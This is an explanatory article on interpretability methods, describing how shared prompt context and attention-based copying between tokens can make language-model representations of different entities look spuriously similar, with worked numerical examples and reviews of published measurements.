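# How shared context windows create spurious similarity between representations of different entities in language models

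## What researchers compare when a prompt describes several entities

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a language model to understand what it computes. They often record the vectors (long lists of numbers) that the model produces as it processes a text, and compare them. For example, a researcher might record one vector for each character in the prompt "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is tall." and find that Alice's vector is more similar to Carol's than to Bob's. The natural inference is that the model represents tallness, since the two tall characters have similar vectors.

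That inference may be right, but the three characters also appear in the same text, and some are mentioned closer together than others. Either fact can change how similar their vectors are, regardless of the heights described in the prompt.

The first two sentences of the prompt come from *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how models keep track of several entities at once. An entity here is any person or thing that a prompt gives properties to.

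### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If the names are short and common, each sentence of the prompt has four tokens (the name, "is", the trait word and the full stop), so the whole prompt has twelve. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, the open model that Bogdan and Lindsey mostly use, has 64 layers.

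Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any token, it is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers usually use "a token's representation at a layer" to mean the residual stream at that token and layer.

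Each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens. At a given token, each attention head gives a weight to every token it can read, sums information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, the residual stream is the only channel that carries information between parts of the model across layers and positions. So if a word in Alice's sentence affects the vector at a word in Bob's, attention carried the information there.

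Absorbing context is useful because a vector that took in nothing from its surroundings could not distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the US state. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vectors for these two entities were mixed together at the input of Llama-2 7B and clearly separated by the eighth layer.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the usual design for text generation, an attention head can read only the current token and earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard for the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

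The restriction makes comparisons among the three characters uneven. The vectors in Alice's sentence are the same whether or not Bob's and Carol's sentences follow, but Bob's vectors can contain information from Alice's sentence, and Carol's can contain information from both earlier sentences. Comparing Alice with Carol at their full stops therefore means comparing a vector the model computed from four tokens with one it computed from twelve. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly for a related reason, because they believe that part of the stream at one token is often reserved for information about other tokens.

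Shared context here means the text of one prompt, which the model processes in one pass. A prompt of twelve tokens is enough, so the size of the context window, a term that usually refers to a length limit, does not matter here. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and gives a maximum of a million tokens for the company's larger models. Two separate prompts have no shared context, however large the window, because attention heads cannot move information from one to the other.

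### Where to read the vector

Every token has its own vector at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which token's vector will represent an entity in the prompt, such as Alice. The chosen token's position is called the readout position, and the choice affects how a similarity between two entities' vectors can be interpreted.

Reading the vector at each character's name fails in this prompt. When the model reaches "Carol", it has processed that Alice is tall and that Bob is cool, but nothing about Carol, so any similarity between the vectors at "Alice" and "Carol" cannot come from Carol's height. Sakata and colleagues read at the last token of a mention because earlier work had found information about the entity concentrated there. They get around the problem by feeding each sentence in twice and reading the second mention, which can contain information from the whole sentence. If the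 three-character prompt were doubled in the same way, the second "Alice" could contain information about Alice's trait, but also about Bob's and Carol's.

At the trait word, each vector can carry information about the character's trait, but Alice's and Carol's vectors both start from the embedding of "tall" and Bob's starts from the embedding of "cool", so the two "tall" vectors are alike before the first layer. To test for the property rather than the word, the prompt would have to describe Carol with a different word of similar meaning, such as "lanky".

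The full stop avoids both difficulties, since it comes after the whole description and is the same token for every character. Bogdan and Lindsey used it for their main experiment, which had 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. They recorded the layer 45 vector at every sentence-ending full stop. Their preliminary analyses suggested that full stops carried trait information more robustly than random tokens. That information included the traits of earlier characters, which remain readable on later tokens, so the vector at a full stop in Bob's description can also carry Alice's trait if she was described before him.

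### How to compare vectors

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. The measure adds up agreement over all the dimensions, so we can't tell from a value of 0.8 whether the vectors are similar in what they encode about height, the story or something else.

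A more selective method is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads one property from the vectors, such as which of fifteen traits a character has. If the probe predicts that property accurately from vectors it has not seen, the vectors contain the information in some form. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard caution that high accuracy shows a correlation between vectors and labels but is not evidence that the model uses the information.

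Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot vectors on the first two directions. Whatever varies most will dominate the plot, which may be the trait or the position in the text.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to language models from neuroscience. A researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of items and arranges the results in a square table with zeros down the diagonal, the basic form that *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes. The researcher then correlates this table with another one, which may come from a different system or from a hypothesis. *Representational geometry* explains that the method is appealing because two tables are easy to correlate even when nobody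 knows which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

With three characters, the table has only three distinct entries. If tallness drives the similarities, Alice and Carol should be close and Bob far from both. If nearness in the prompt drives them, Bob, who is described between the other two, should be close to both, and Alice and Carol should be the most distant pair. If the order were instead "Alice is tall. Carol is tall. Bob is cool.", both hypotheses would predict that Alice is closer to Carol than to Bob, so a researcher who ran only this version could not tell them apart from that comparison.

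Good designs deliberately make competing explanations predict different patterns of similarity, so that a result supporting one can't be mistaken for a result supporting the other. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with prompts in which abstract variables predicted one pattern and literal tokens predicted another. Some attention heads matched the pattern for the variables, and others matched the pattern for the tokens.

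### Why two vectors may be alike

Alice's and Carol's vectors may be similar because the characters share a property, because both vectors contain information from the same surrounding text, or because the characters appear near each other or in similar positions in the list. A similarity score alone can't distinguish between these causes, so researchers can mistake the effects of shared text or position for a shared property.

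*Opening the Black Box* (2023), which analyses a language model on non-language tasks, computes similarities among the tokens of a single input. It interprets close vectors as a sign that, in general, the model has learned to associate the tokens with similar semantic or syntactic properties. That may often be true, but the tokens' shared context can also make their vectors similar, and the similarities alone don't show how much it contributes.

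When Bogdan and Lindsey train probes, they keep all the vectors from a prompt together in either the training data or the test data. They do this because the characters in a prompt "share narrative context", and dividing their vectors between the two sets could inflate the probes' accuracy.

Older evidence on the effect of nearness comes from BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each surrounding token contributes to a token's vector and found that the closest neighbours contribute most at every depth, although distant tokens contribute relatively more in later layers. Position in a list may also matter. *Talking Heads* reports a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that indexes items by their place in a list, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether models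 tag the first and second of two entity–attribute pairs with separate IDs. Such codes could make the first characters described in two unrelated prompts look alike, and if neighbouring places have similar codes, they could also make neighbours within one prompt look alike.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each character's vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a name part of length 1, a trait part of length 1, and a part of length 2 that comes from the surrounding text and is identical for everyone in the prompt. Alice and Carol, who are both tall, then have a cosine similarity of 5/6 (0.83), while Alice and Bob, who is cool instead of tall, have 4/6 (0.67). The tall pair is still more similar. But two tall characters from prompts with unrelated surrounding text would have a similarity of only 1/6 (0.17). Someone who compared pairs within a prompt with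 pairs across prompts would conclude that Alice resembles Bob far more than she resembles a tall character from another prompt.

Text that affects every character's vector equally doesn't change how pairs of characters within a prompt rank by similarity, but the characters' nearness to each other in the prompt can. This can happen, for example, when the vectors have no common part but each includes a copy of the previous character's name and trait parts at 0.6 of their strength.

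| Pair | Same trait? | Neighbours? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Carol | no | yes | 0.66 |
| Alice and Bob | no | yes | 0.51 |
| Alice and Carol | yes | no | 0.43 |

The two characters with the same trait are now the least similar pair. Alice and Bob become more similar than Alice and Carol once the copy exceeds half strength.

The result assumes that the copied parts keep their original directions, which may not be true in real models. A model could write the copy into other directions, and Bogdan and Lindsey find that this is largely what happens for traits. The distortion of a plain cosine would then be much smaller than in the table. The table shows how copying could change a similarity score, but its numbers are not estimates for any actual model.

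### What "spurious" means

The similarity between neighbours is real, and anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt will get essentially the same vectors and the same cosine. It is spurious only in the sense that it is not evidence for the property under study.

Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty with RSA. In *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, Milne, Staeubli and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers in a brain scanner ambiguous black-and-white images, then the photographs behind them, then the ambiguous images again. People can recognise an ambiguous image after seeing its photograph, and the team tested whether the brain's response to the image also becomes more like its response to the photograph. They tried four ways of arranging the images over the scanning session. Some produced a strong learning effect in the primary visual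 cortex, but also in a region that handles touch, where nobody would expect one. The effect arose because responses recorded close together in time resemble each other. Correcting for this removed it from both regions, although the visual cortex still carried information about which image was on the screen. The study is small, with four volunteers per arrangement, but *Representational structure or task structure?* had already derived a bias of this kind mathematically and found it especially severe when the signal is weak and the order of conditions is not fully counterbalanced.

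The parallel with brain scans is limited. Much of the similarity between neighbouring scans is noise from breathing, head movement and drift in the equipment. In a language model, attention put the shared information into the vectors, and the model may use it later. Whether the similarity is spurious therefore depends on the research question. It would mislead a researcher studying how the model represents tallness, but it could be what a researcher needs to measure when studying how the model keeps track of who came after Alice.

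## How attention carries one entity's description into another's vector

Alice's height can affect Bob's vector only if an attention head moves information about it there. A head adds a weighted sum to a vector, and this sum is simple enough to follow by hand for the prompt "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is tall."

### What one head adds

Number the prompt's tokens from 1 to 12. The names are then tokens 1, 5 and 9, the trait words are 3, 7 and 11, and the full stops are 4, 8 and 12. A single attention head updates the vector at token *t* as follows:

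$$h_t \;\leftarrow\; h_t + \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, h_s$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the residual stream at token *t* before the head acts, and *h<sub>s</sub>* is the residual stream at a token *s* that the head can read, either *t* itself or an earlier token. The weight *a<sub>ts</sub>* is the share of the head's attention at *t* that goes to *s*, and the weights for a given *t* add up to 1. The matrix *W<sub>V</sub>* compresses *h<sub>s</sub>* into a much shorter vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long, and the matrix *W<sub>O</sub>* expands the result back to full length. The model learns both matrices in training and applies them unchanged to every token of every prompt. A layer has many heads, and the model adds up their contributions. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) note in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* that,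 in a typical model, a normalising step rescales each vector before the head reads it.

The weights come from comparing tokens. The head computes a query vector *q<sub>t</sub>* from *h<sub>t</sub>* and a key vector *k<sub>s</sub>* from each *h<sub>s</sub>*, and takes their dot product as a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u)}$$

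Softmax gives every earlier token some weight, however small, because an exponential is never zero. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build much of their theory on this property because it means softmax cannot completely disconnect two tokens that the architecture allows to interact.

Elhage and colleagues write the update in this form because it separates which positions a head attends to (the weights) from what it moves (the matrix *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*). Suppose a head at "Bob" puts half its weight on Alice's full stop because the full stop marks the end of a sentence. The head then adds half of *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>h*<sub>4</sub> to Bob's vector, including anything about Alice's height that passes through the matrix, even if her height had no effect on the score. The formula doesn't label the addition as Alice's, so if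 the model is to keep the two characters' traits apart, the direction of the added vector has to indicate whose traits they are.

### Why nearby tokens get so much of the weight

Nearby words are often the most useful for predicting the next word. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

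Models also have built-in ways to take distance into account. The most direct is a decay mask, which subtracts a penalty from each score proportional to the distance between the two tokens. With a penalty of 0.5 per token and otherwise equal scores, a head at Carol's full stop would give Bob's "cool" about seven times the weight of Alice's "tall", which is four tokens further back.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position, so an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that certain heads in Google's Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token, rely mostly on the fastest rotations and attend almost purely by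 position.

The preference for nearby tokens also appears in averages. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) averaged the attention scores of Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B over Wikipedia text and found the highest values on the current token and its near neighbours. But in the 4-billion-parameter models that *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) examined, the share of attention within a five-token window shrank later in the sequence. If this holds more widely, characters described late in a long prompt may absorb less from their immediate neighbours than characters described early. This is an inference, since neither study looked at entities.

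Heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one are called previous-token heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes their best-known function, supplying the first half of an induction circuit. In our prompt, a previous-token head copies information about "Alice" into the vector at the next token, "is". If "Alice" appears again later, a second head can attend to that "is", because its vector records that the previous token was "Alice", and raise the probability that "is" comes next. The circuit depends on one token's vector holding information about another token, so the model needs at least some mixing between neighbouring tokens.

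Attention to the previous token is also spread across more heads than the name "previous-token head" suggests. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. One head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but many others also put a substantial share there. The team traced this to a pair of weight components, one query and one key, that spans several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

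The same query component also works with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and". Together they direct attention to recent full stops and commas, at distances that vary between heads. This could matter for studies that read an entity's vector at the full stop after its description. If larger models behave the same way, later tokens are especially likely to copy information from the full stop after Alice's description, which is also the token that holds the most information about her.

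### How information travels further

A previous-token head copies information from only one token back, but the information in that token's vector changes with depth. In the first layer, the vector at the full stop after Alice's description is just the embedding of a full stop, so copying it into "Bob" adds no information about Alice. A few layers later, other heads may have moved information from "Alice" and "tall" into that full stop, in which case a previous-token head copies her description into the vector at "Bob".

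Elhage and colleagues call such chains virtual attention heads. When a head in one layer moves information that an earlier head has already moved, the pair acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in sequence attend two tokens back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggested that chains may already produce that pattern. In their two-layer model, removing all such chains made little difference to the predictions. They expected chains to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

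*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) uses "runway" to mean all the indirect routes between two tokens. Four tokens lie between Alice's "tall" and Bob's full stop. Information can pass directly or stop at any combination of the four, which gives one direct route and fifteen indirect ones. From "tall" to Carol's full stop there are 255 indirect routes. A model needs nine layers to use the longest of them, and Qwen3-32B has many more.

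The preprint also derives a limit on how strongly a change at one token can affect another. For two layers, the limit is proportional to the relevant entry of this product:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

*A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the tables of attention weights in the two layers, and *I* stands for what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The last term contains the indirect routes. If "Bob" gives "tall" a weight of 0.4 in the first layer and Bob's full stop gives "Bob" a weight of 0.3 in the second, the route through "Bob" contributes 0.12. The vector at Bob's full stop can therefore pick up information about Alice's height even if the full stop gives her tokens very little weight. This is a ceiling on the influence, which may be much smaller in a real model.

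Lee and Clark make a second argument, which applies to text shared by all the characters. If every token's key contains the same component, that component adds the same amount to all of a given token's attention scores, so softmax returns the same weights as before. The head still copies the component along with everything else. On this account, whatever all the tokens have in common barely affects the attention weights but still passes from layer to layer. The derivation assumes that each vector splits cleanly into the token's own content and what it has absorbed, which may not hold in trained models, but it gives a reason to expect a shared part in the characters' vectors.

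Wu and colleagues show that distance penalties favour recent tokens within each layer, but stacking layers favours the earliest tokens, because they reach later ones by more routes. Without a distance penalty, their equations imply that every token's representation would come entirely from the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. The equations assume one head per layer and no residual stream, so this limit exaggerates what happens in a trained model. Still, because the two effects oppose each other, similarity may not fall smoothly with distance.

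### Earlier and later characters are not on equal terms

The sum in the update runs only over tokens up to *t*. Adding layers doesn't let in information from later tokens, because each layer either moves information to a later token or leaves it where it is. The table shows which traits stated in the prompt each vector can contain.

| Vector read at | Alice's trait | Bob's trait | Carol's trait |
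|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | no | no | no |
| Alice's full stop | yes | no | no |
| "Bob" | yes | no | no |
| Bob's full stop | yes | yes | no |
| "Carol" | yes | yes | no |
| Carol's full stop | yes | yes | yes |

The vector at "Bob" can carry Alice's trait but not Bob's, because the text hasn't described him yet. A researcher who found "tall" there and took the vector to represent Bob would attribute Alice's height to him. Bogdan and Lindsey avoid this error in their experiment by probing for a character's trait only at tokens from that character's description onwards.

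Swapping the first two sentences would reverse the direction of copying, so Alice's vector might contain Bob's trait instead. Any similarity due to copying therefore depends partly on the order of the sentences, which the researcher usually chose.

### The three characters in numbers

The previous section used separate made-up examples for shared text and copying. Combining the two shows how the wrong pair of characters can have the highest similarity even though a different pair shares a trait.

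Give each name, each trait and the shared text a vector of length 1, with all of these vectors perpendicular to one another. Each character's vector at the full stop is the sum of a name, a trait and the shared text. Then apply one round of mixing, in which Bob and Carol each also receive half of the preceding character's name and trait:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice} &= n_A + \text{tall} + x \\
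\text{Bob} &= n_B + \text{cool} + x + \tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + \text{tall}) \\
\text{Carol} &= n_C + \text{tall} + x + \tfrac{1}{2}(n_B + \text{cool})
\end{aligned}
$$

The *n* vectors stand for the names and *x* for the shared text. The dot product of Bob's and Carol's vectors is 2.5. The shared text contributes 1, and the copies of Bob's name and trait in Carol's vector together contribute another 1. The last 0.5 comes from the tallness copied from Alice's vector into Bob's, which matches Carol's own. Both vectors have length √3.5, so their cosine similarity is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71.

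| Pair | Same trait? | Separate prompts | One prompt | One prompt, shared text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | no | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Alice and Carol | yes | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Bob and Carol | no | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model. When the characters appear in separate prompts with the same template, the two tall characters are twice as similar as either mixed pair. When they share one prompt, the most similar pair is Bob and Carol, who have different traits, and Alice is equally similar to both. The example uses half-strength copying, but Bob and Carol become more similar than the tall pair once copying exceeds about 36% of full strength.

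One remedy is to subtract an average vector before computing similarities. Adler and colleagues do this for every measure they report, because a few dimensions can dominate similarity scores while contributing little to a model's behaviour. In our example, a researcher could average the vectors from many prompts that share a template but use different names and traits. The average would keep the full contribution of the shared text, which is in every prompt, but little of any name or trait, since each appears in only a few. Subtracting the average therefore leaves roughly the values in the last column.

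The shared text's contribution is gone, but Bob and Carol are still the most similar pair. Carol's vector contains Bob's name and trait because Bob came just before her in this prompt, and an average over other prompts does not include that information. Subtracting the average of only the three vectors in the table does not help either. All three similarities become negative, but Bob and Carol remain the closest pair, at −0.38 compared with −0.55 for each of the other two pairs.

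### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a head copies half of everything it reads. An actual head passes on much less, because *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>* has low rank. Everything the head moves must fit through an intermediate vector that, according to Elhage and colleagues, has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the residual stream. A head might therefore pass on a trait and drop the name. If Bob and Carol each receive half of the preceding trait and nothing else, the tall pair remains slightly more similar, at 0.64 against 0.62 for Bob and Carol.

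Bushnaq and colleagues found what they describe as weak evidence that the heads involved in previous-token behaviour in their small model read from largely different parts of the residual stream. This would let the heads together move more information than one head could.

The matrix can also rotate what it copies. Suppose the copies again arrive at half strength, but in new directions perpendicular to the originals. The similarities are then 0.31 for Alice and Bob, 0.62 for Alice and Carol, and 0.29 for Bob and Carol, close to the values for separate prompts. Bogdan and Lindsey found that models largely store the previous character's trait in separate directions, which suggests that this case is more realistic for traits.

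Later layers may also remove what earlier ones added. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons read information from the residual stream and write its negative back, which clears space. Feed-forward layers also transform the mixture in ways that can't be described as a sum of fixed parts. The update formula shows that one character's description can enter another's vector and where it can come from, but measuring how much arrives, and in which directions, requires experiments on trained models.

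### Cutting the attention to a name

One such experiment removes the attention links. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, prompts that mention one famous person and then ask for the name, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" They used 100 names in five templates. To answer, the model only has to copy a word from the prompt.

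In the main test, the team stopped context tokens from receiving any information from the name. Context tokens are all the tokens in the prompt except the name and the final position, where the answer begins. The team set the attention weights from context tokens to the name to zero after softmax, which left all other weights unchanged. This removed every term from the update in which *t* is a context token and *s* is part of the name. The final position could still attend to the name directly.

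Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but didn't copy the name exactly, answering "George" for Orwell or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for Tolkien. In two of the five templates, it also frequently named the wrong thing or gave no name. For example, when asked to find the person among "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute", it answered "Mouse".

In those two templates, cutting the context tokens off from the name had also reduced the final position's attention to the name in late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its original strength, almost all the answers again referred to the right person.

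They then restored the context tokens' access to the name in only two layers at a time. Restoring layers 5 and 6, layers 12 and 13, or layers 19 and 20 substantially raised the rate of exact copying in both templates, and the earliest pair was the most effective overall. They conclude that context tokens need only one or two layers of attention to store the critical information in their vectors. For prompts with several characters, this suggests that mixing can happen early, without building up slowly over dozens of layers. However, the study used only one person per prompt and did not measure whether any vectors became more similar.

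According to He and colleagues, the information deposited in context tokens mostly guides later attention towards the name and is generally not the name itself. When they instead blocked the final position from reading the name and left the context tokens untouched, almost every answer was wrong. If those tokens had held usable copies of the name, the model should have recovered it at least some of the time. This counts against taking the worked example literally, with half of Alice's name in Bob's vector. It doesn't rule out a trace that a probe could find but the model doesn't use to answer this question.

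Descriptions may be an exception. With the name still blocked, adding a phrase such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" substantially increased the number of correct answers, although most were still wrong. A false description, or the phrase "a human", helped little or not at all. The team takes this as evidence that an accurate and specific description can store some information about the person it describes, and argues that the model could not have guessed the name because "a physicist" fits many people. That argument is not fully convincing for names as famous as Einstein and Newton, because a model that simply guessed a well-known physicist would also do better with a true description than with a false or vague one. Running the same prompts without the name would show how often such guesses succeed.

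## How much more alike are tokens from the same text?

Several studies have measured how similar tokens from the same text are, but mostly for ordinary words in ordinary writing. Most report that sharing a text makes tokens more alike. The size of the increase depends on the model and on how the researchers correct for the similarity that all tokens share.

### Why a raw cosine needs a baseline

In some models, a cosine of 0.8 between Alice's vector and Bob's is no higher than the cosine between two tokens from unrelated texts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the vectors at the last tokens of different prompts. The average cosine was around 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little from layer to layer.

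Unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity when a model's vectors for all tokens, in every text, share a large common part. Suppose each vector is the sum of this common part and a part of its own of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. If the common part has length *m*, the cosine between two unrelated tokens is *m*²/(*m*² + 1). A common part of length 2 gives 0.8, and one of length 0.5 gives 0.2.

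*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions drove most of the variation in similarity between tokens. Removing a single one often completely changed which tokens were similar to each other. These dimensions seemed to handle things like punctuation and position, which is a problem for anyone who reads an entity's vector at a full stop.

*OrthoRank* (2025) describes a more recent example of a shared direction. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the "sink" token, usually the first in the text, receives a large share of the attention, and the vectors of other tokens gradually turn towards its vector.

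There are two common corrections. A researcher can subtract the average cosine of unrelated tokens from the score, or remove the common part from the vectors before computing any cosines. The choice matters more than it might seem. Suppose that sharing a text gives the tokens' own parts a cosine of 0.5:

| | Common part of length 2 | Common part of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tokens | 0.80 | 0.20 |
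| Tokens from the same text | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Difference between the two scores | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Same text, common part removed first | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The effect of sharing a text is identical in both columns, but subtracting the scores makes it look four times smaller in the model with the higher baseline. Removing the common part avoids this, as long as the researcher estimates it from many unrelated texts. An average over a single text would also include what that text's tokens share, so removing it would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

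### Words from the same sentence

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports the best-known measurements, which cover BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. For each sentence, Ethayarajh averaged the word vectors and computed the cosine between each word's vector and that average. He then subtracted a baseline, the average cosine between random words from different contexts. In GPT-2, the baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

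After the correction, words in the same sentence became more alike in ELMo's upper layers. In BERT they mostly became less alike with depth but stayed above the baseline. The corrected similarity was above 0.20 in all but one layer of these two models. In GPT-2 it was close to zero in most layers and highest in the input layer, before attention has moved any information between tokens. This result matters because GPT-2 is the only one of the three models that, like current text generators, reads only earlier tokens.

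There are two reasons not to lean on these numbers. When the baseline is almost 1, as in GPT-2's last layer, subtracting it leaves almost no room for an effect of any size. The other problem is that the score compares words with a sentence average, while the baseline compares words with each other. A word is part of its own sentence's average, so some similarity is guaranteed. For *n* vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines average *r*, the average cosine with their mean is

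$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

Ten words with a pairwise average of 0.3 would score 0.61, or 0.31 above the baseline, even if they came from ten different books. The arithmetic alone could therefore produce an excess of 0.2 in BERT or ELMo. In GPT-2, the same formula makes the near-zero result harder to explain, because ten random words with a pairwise average of 0.6 would score 0.8. For the excess to be near zero, words in the same sentence would have to be less alike than random words, unless one word had a much longer vector than the rest and pulled the average away from them. The results from all three models are therefore only weak evidence about whether shared context has an effect.

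Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling*. They trained a small four-layer BERT model and measured its last-layer vectors at ten points during training. For every token, they picked one random token from the same sentence and one from another sentence, then compared the average cosine similarity of same-sentence pairs with that of different-sentence pairs.

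| Training steps | Same-sentence cosine ÷ different-sentence cosine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.09 |
| 5,000 | 1.89 |
| 20,000 | 3.59 |
| 250,000 | 3.17 |

By the end of training, the average cosine similarity between tokens from the same sentence was about three times that between tokens from different sentences. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the different-sentence average must have been below 0.32. In a model where that average is 0.8, the ratio couldn't exceed 1.25. The effect also looks much smaller when measured by the straight-line distance between vectors, which was only 16% shorter for tokens from the same sentence.

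The small ratio at the start suggests that the model learns this similarity, rather than attention producing it automatically. Fu and colleagues tested this by training a model with random, frozen word embeddings. It never learned to distinguish tokens in the same sentence from tokens in different sentences. A model with frozen embeddings from a trained BERT learned to do so after around 4,000 steps.

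According to the team, words that often occur together, such as "bank" and "money", first acquire similar embeddings, and the model then pulls the vectors in a sentence towards those embeddings. If so, some of the similarity in the table comes from related vocabulary rather than from one token's content reaching another. Comparing entities at their full stops removes the most direct version of this problem, since all full stops start from the same embedding.

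### One prompt or many in newer models

The evidence for newer models is less direct. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studied all the tokens within each prompt. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, it found that the cosine between tokens of the same prompt increases over the layers of Llama. The second paper found flat values for last tokens from different prompts, and says a rise is expected when the model updates tokens jointly and the same tokens influence all of them. The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a matched comparison because one study used all the tokens of a prompt and the other used only last tokens.

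*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) credits the same team with finding that cosine similarity rises when a prompt's tokens are shuffled. If that is right, tokens can have similar representations without forming coherent sentences, though the shuffled tokens still come from one text's vocabulary.

Viswanathan and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of vectors. They used 2,244 prompts, each cut to 1,024 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, shuffling the tokens before the model read them raised the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's token vectors in the early to middle layers. They note that earlier work, which used only the last token of each prompt, found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Shuffling can therefore raise or lower the dimension, depending on whether the vectors come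 from one prompt or many.

### Neighbouring queries and keys

Some of the highest published similarities come from *DTS*, in which Uğur, Qi and Chen (2026) tried to make models faster by using the similarity of neighbouring vectors to skip redundant attention computations. They gave LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M passages from 50 books and 50 stretches of Wikipedia text at three lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all layers and heads, the cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens was 0.878 to 0.900 for query vectors and 0.835 to 0.864 for key vectors.

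These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the researchers randomly reordered the vectors they had already collected and measured neighbours again. Average similarity was consistently higher in the natural order, but the paper shows the shuffled averages only in a plot. Because the shuffled neighbours still come from the same text, the gap between the two orders estimates how much similarity comes from tokens being close together. Measuring how much comes from sharing a text would require pairs from different texts.

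Part of the gap may come from position rather than content. The team measured the vectors after rotary encoding, which in its standard version rotates the fastest pair of dimensions by one radian per token. Two tokens with identical content in those two dimensions would score 0.54 if adjacent, but about 0 on average if far apart. Reordering puts tokens that were originally far apart side by side, so it would lower the score even if every token had the same content.

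Queries and keys also contain only the small part of the residual stream that a head uses to set its attention weights. Two residual vectors could differ in everything else and still produce nearly identical keys. A cosine of 0.85 between neighbouring keys therefore doesn't imply a cosine of 0.85 between the vectors a researcher would record for Alice and Bob.

### How similarity changes with distance

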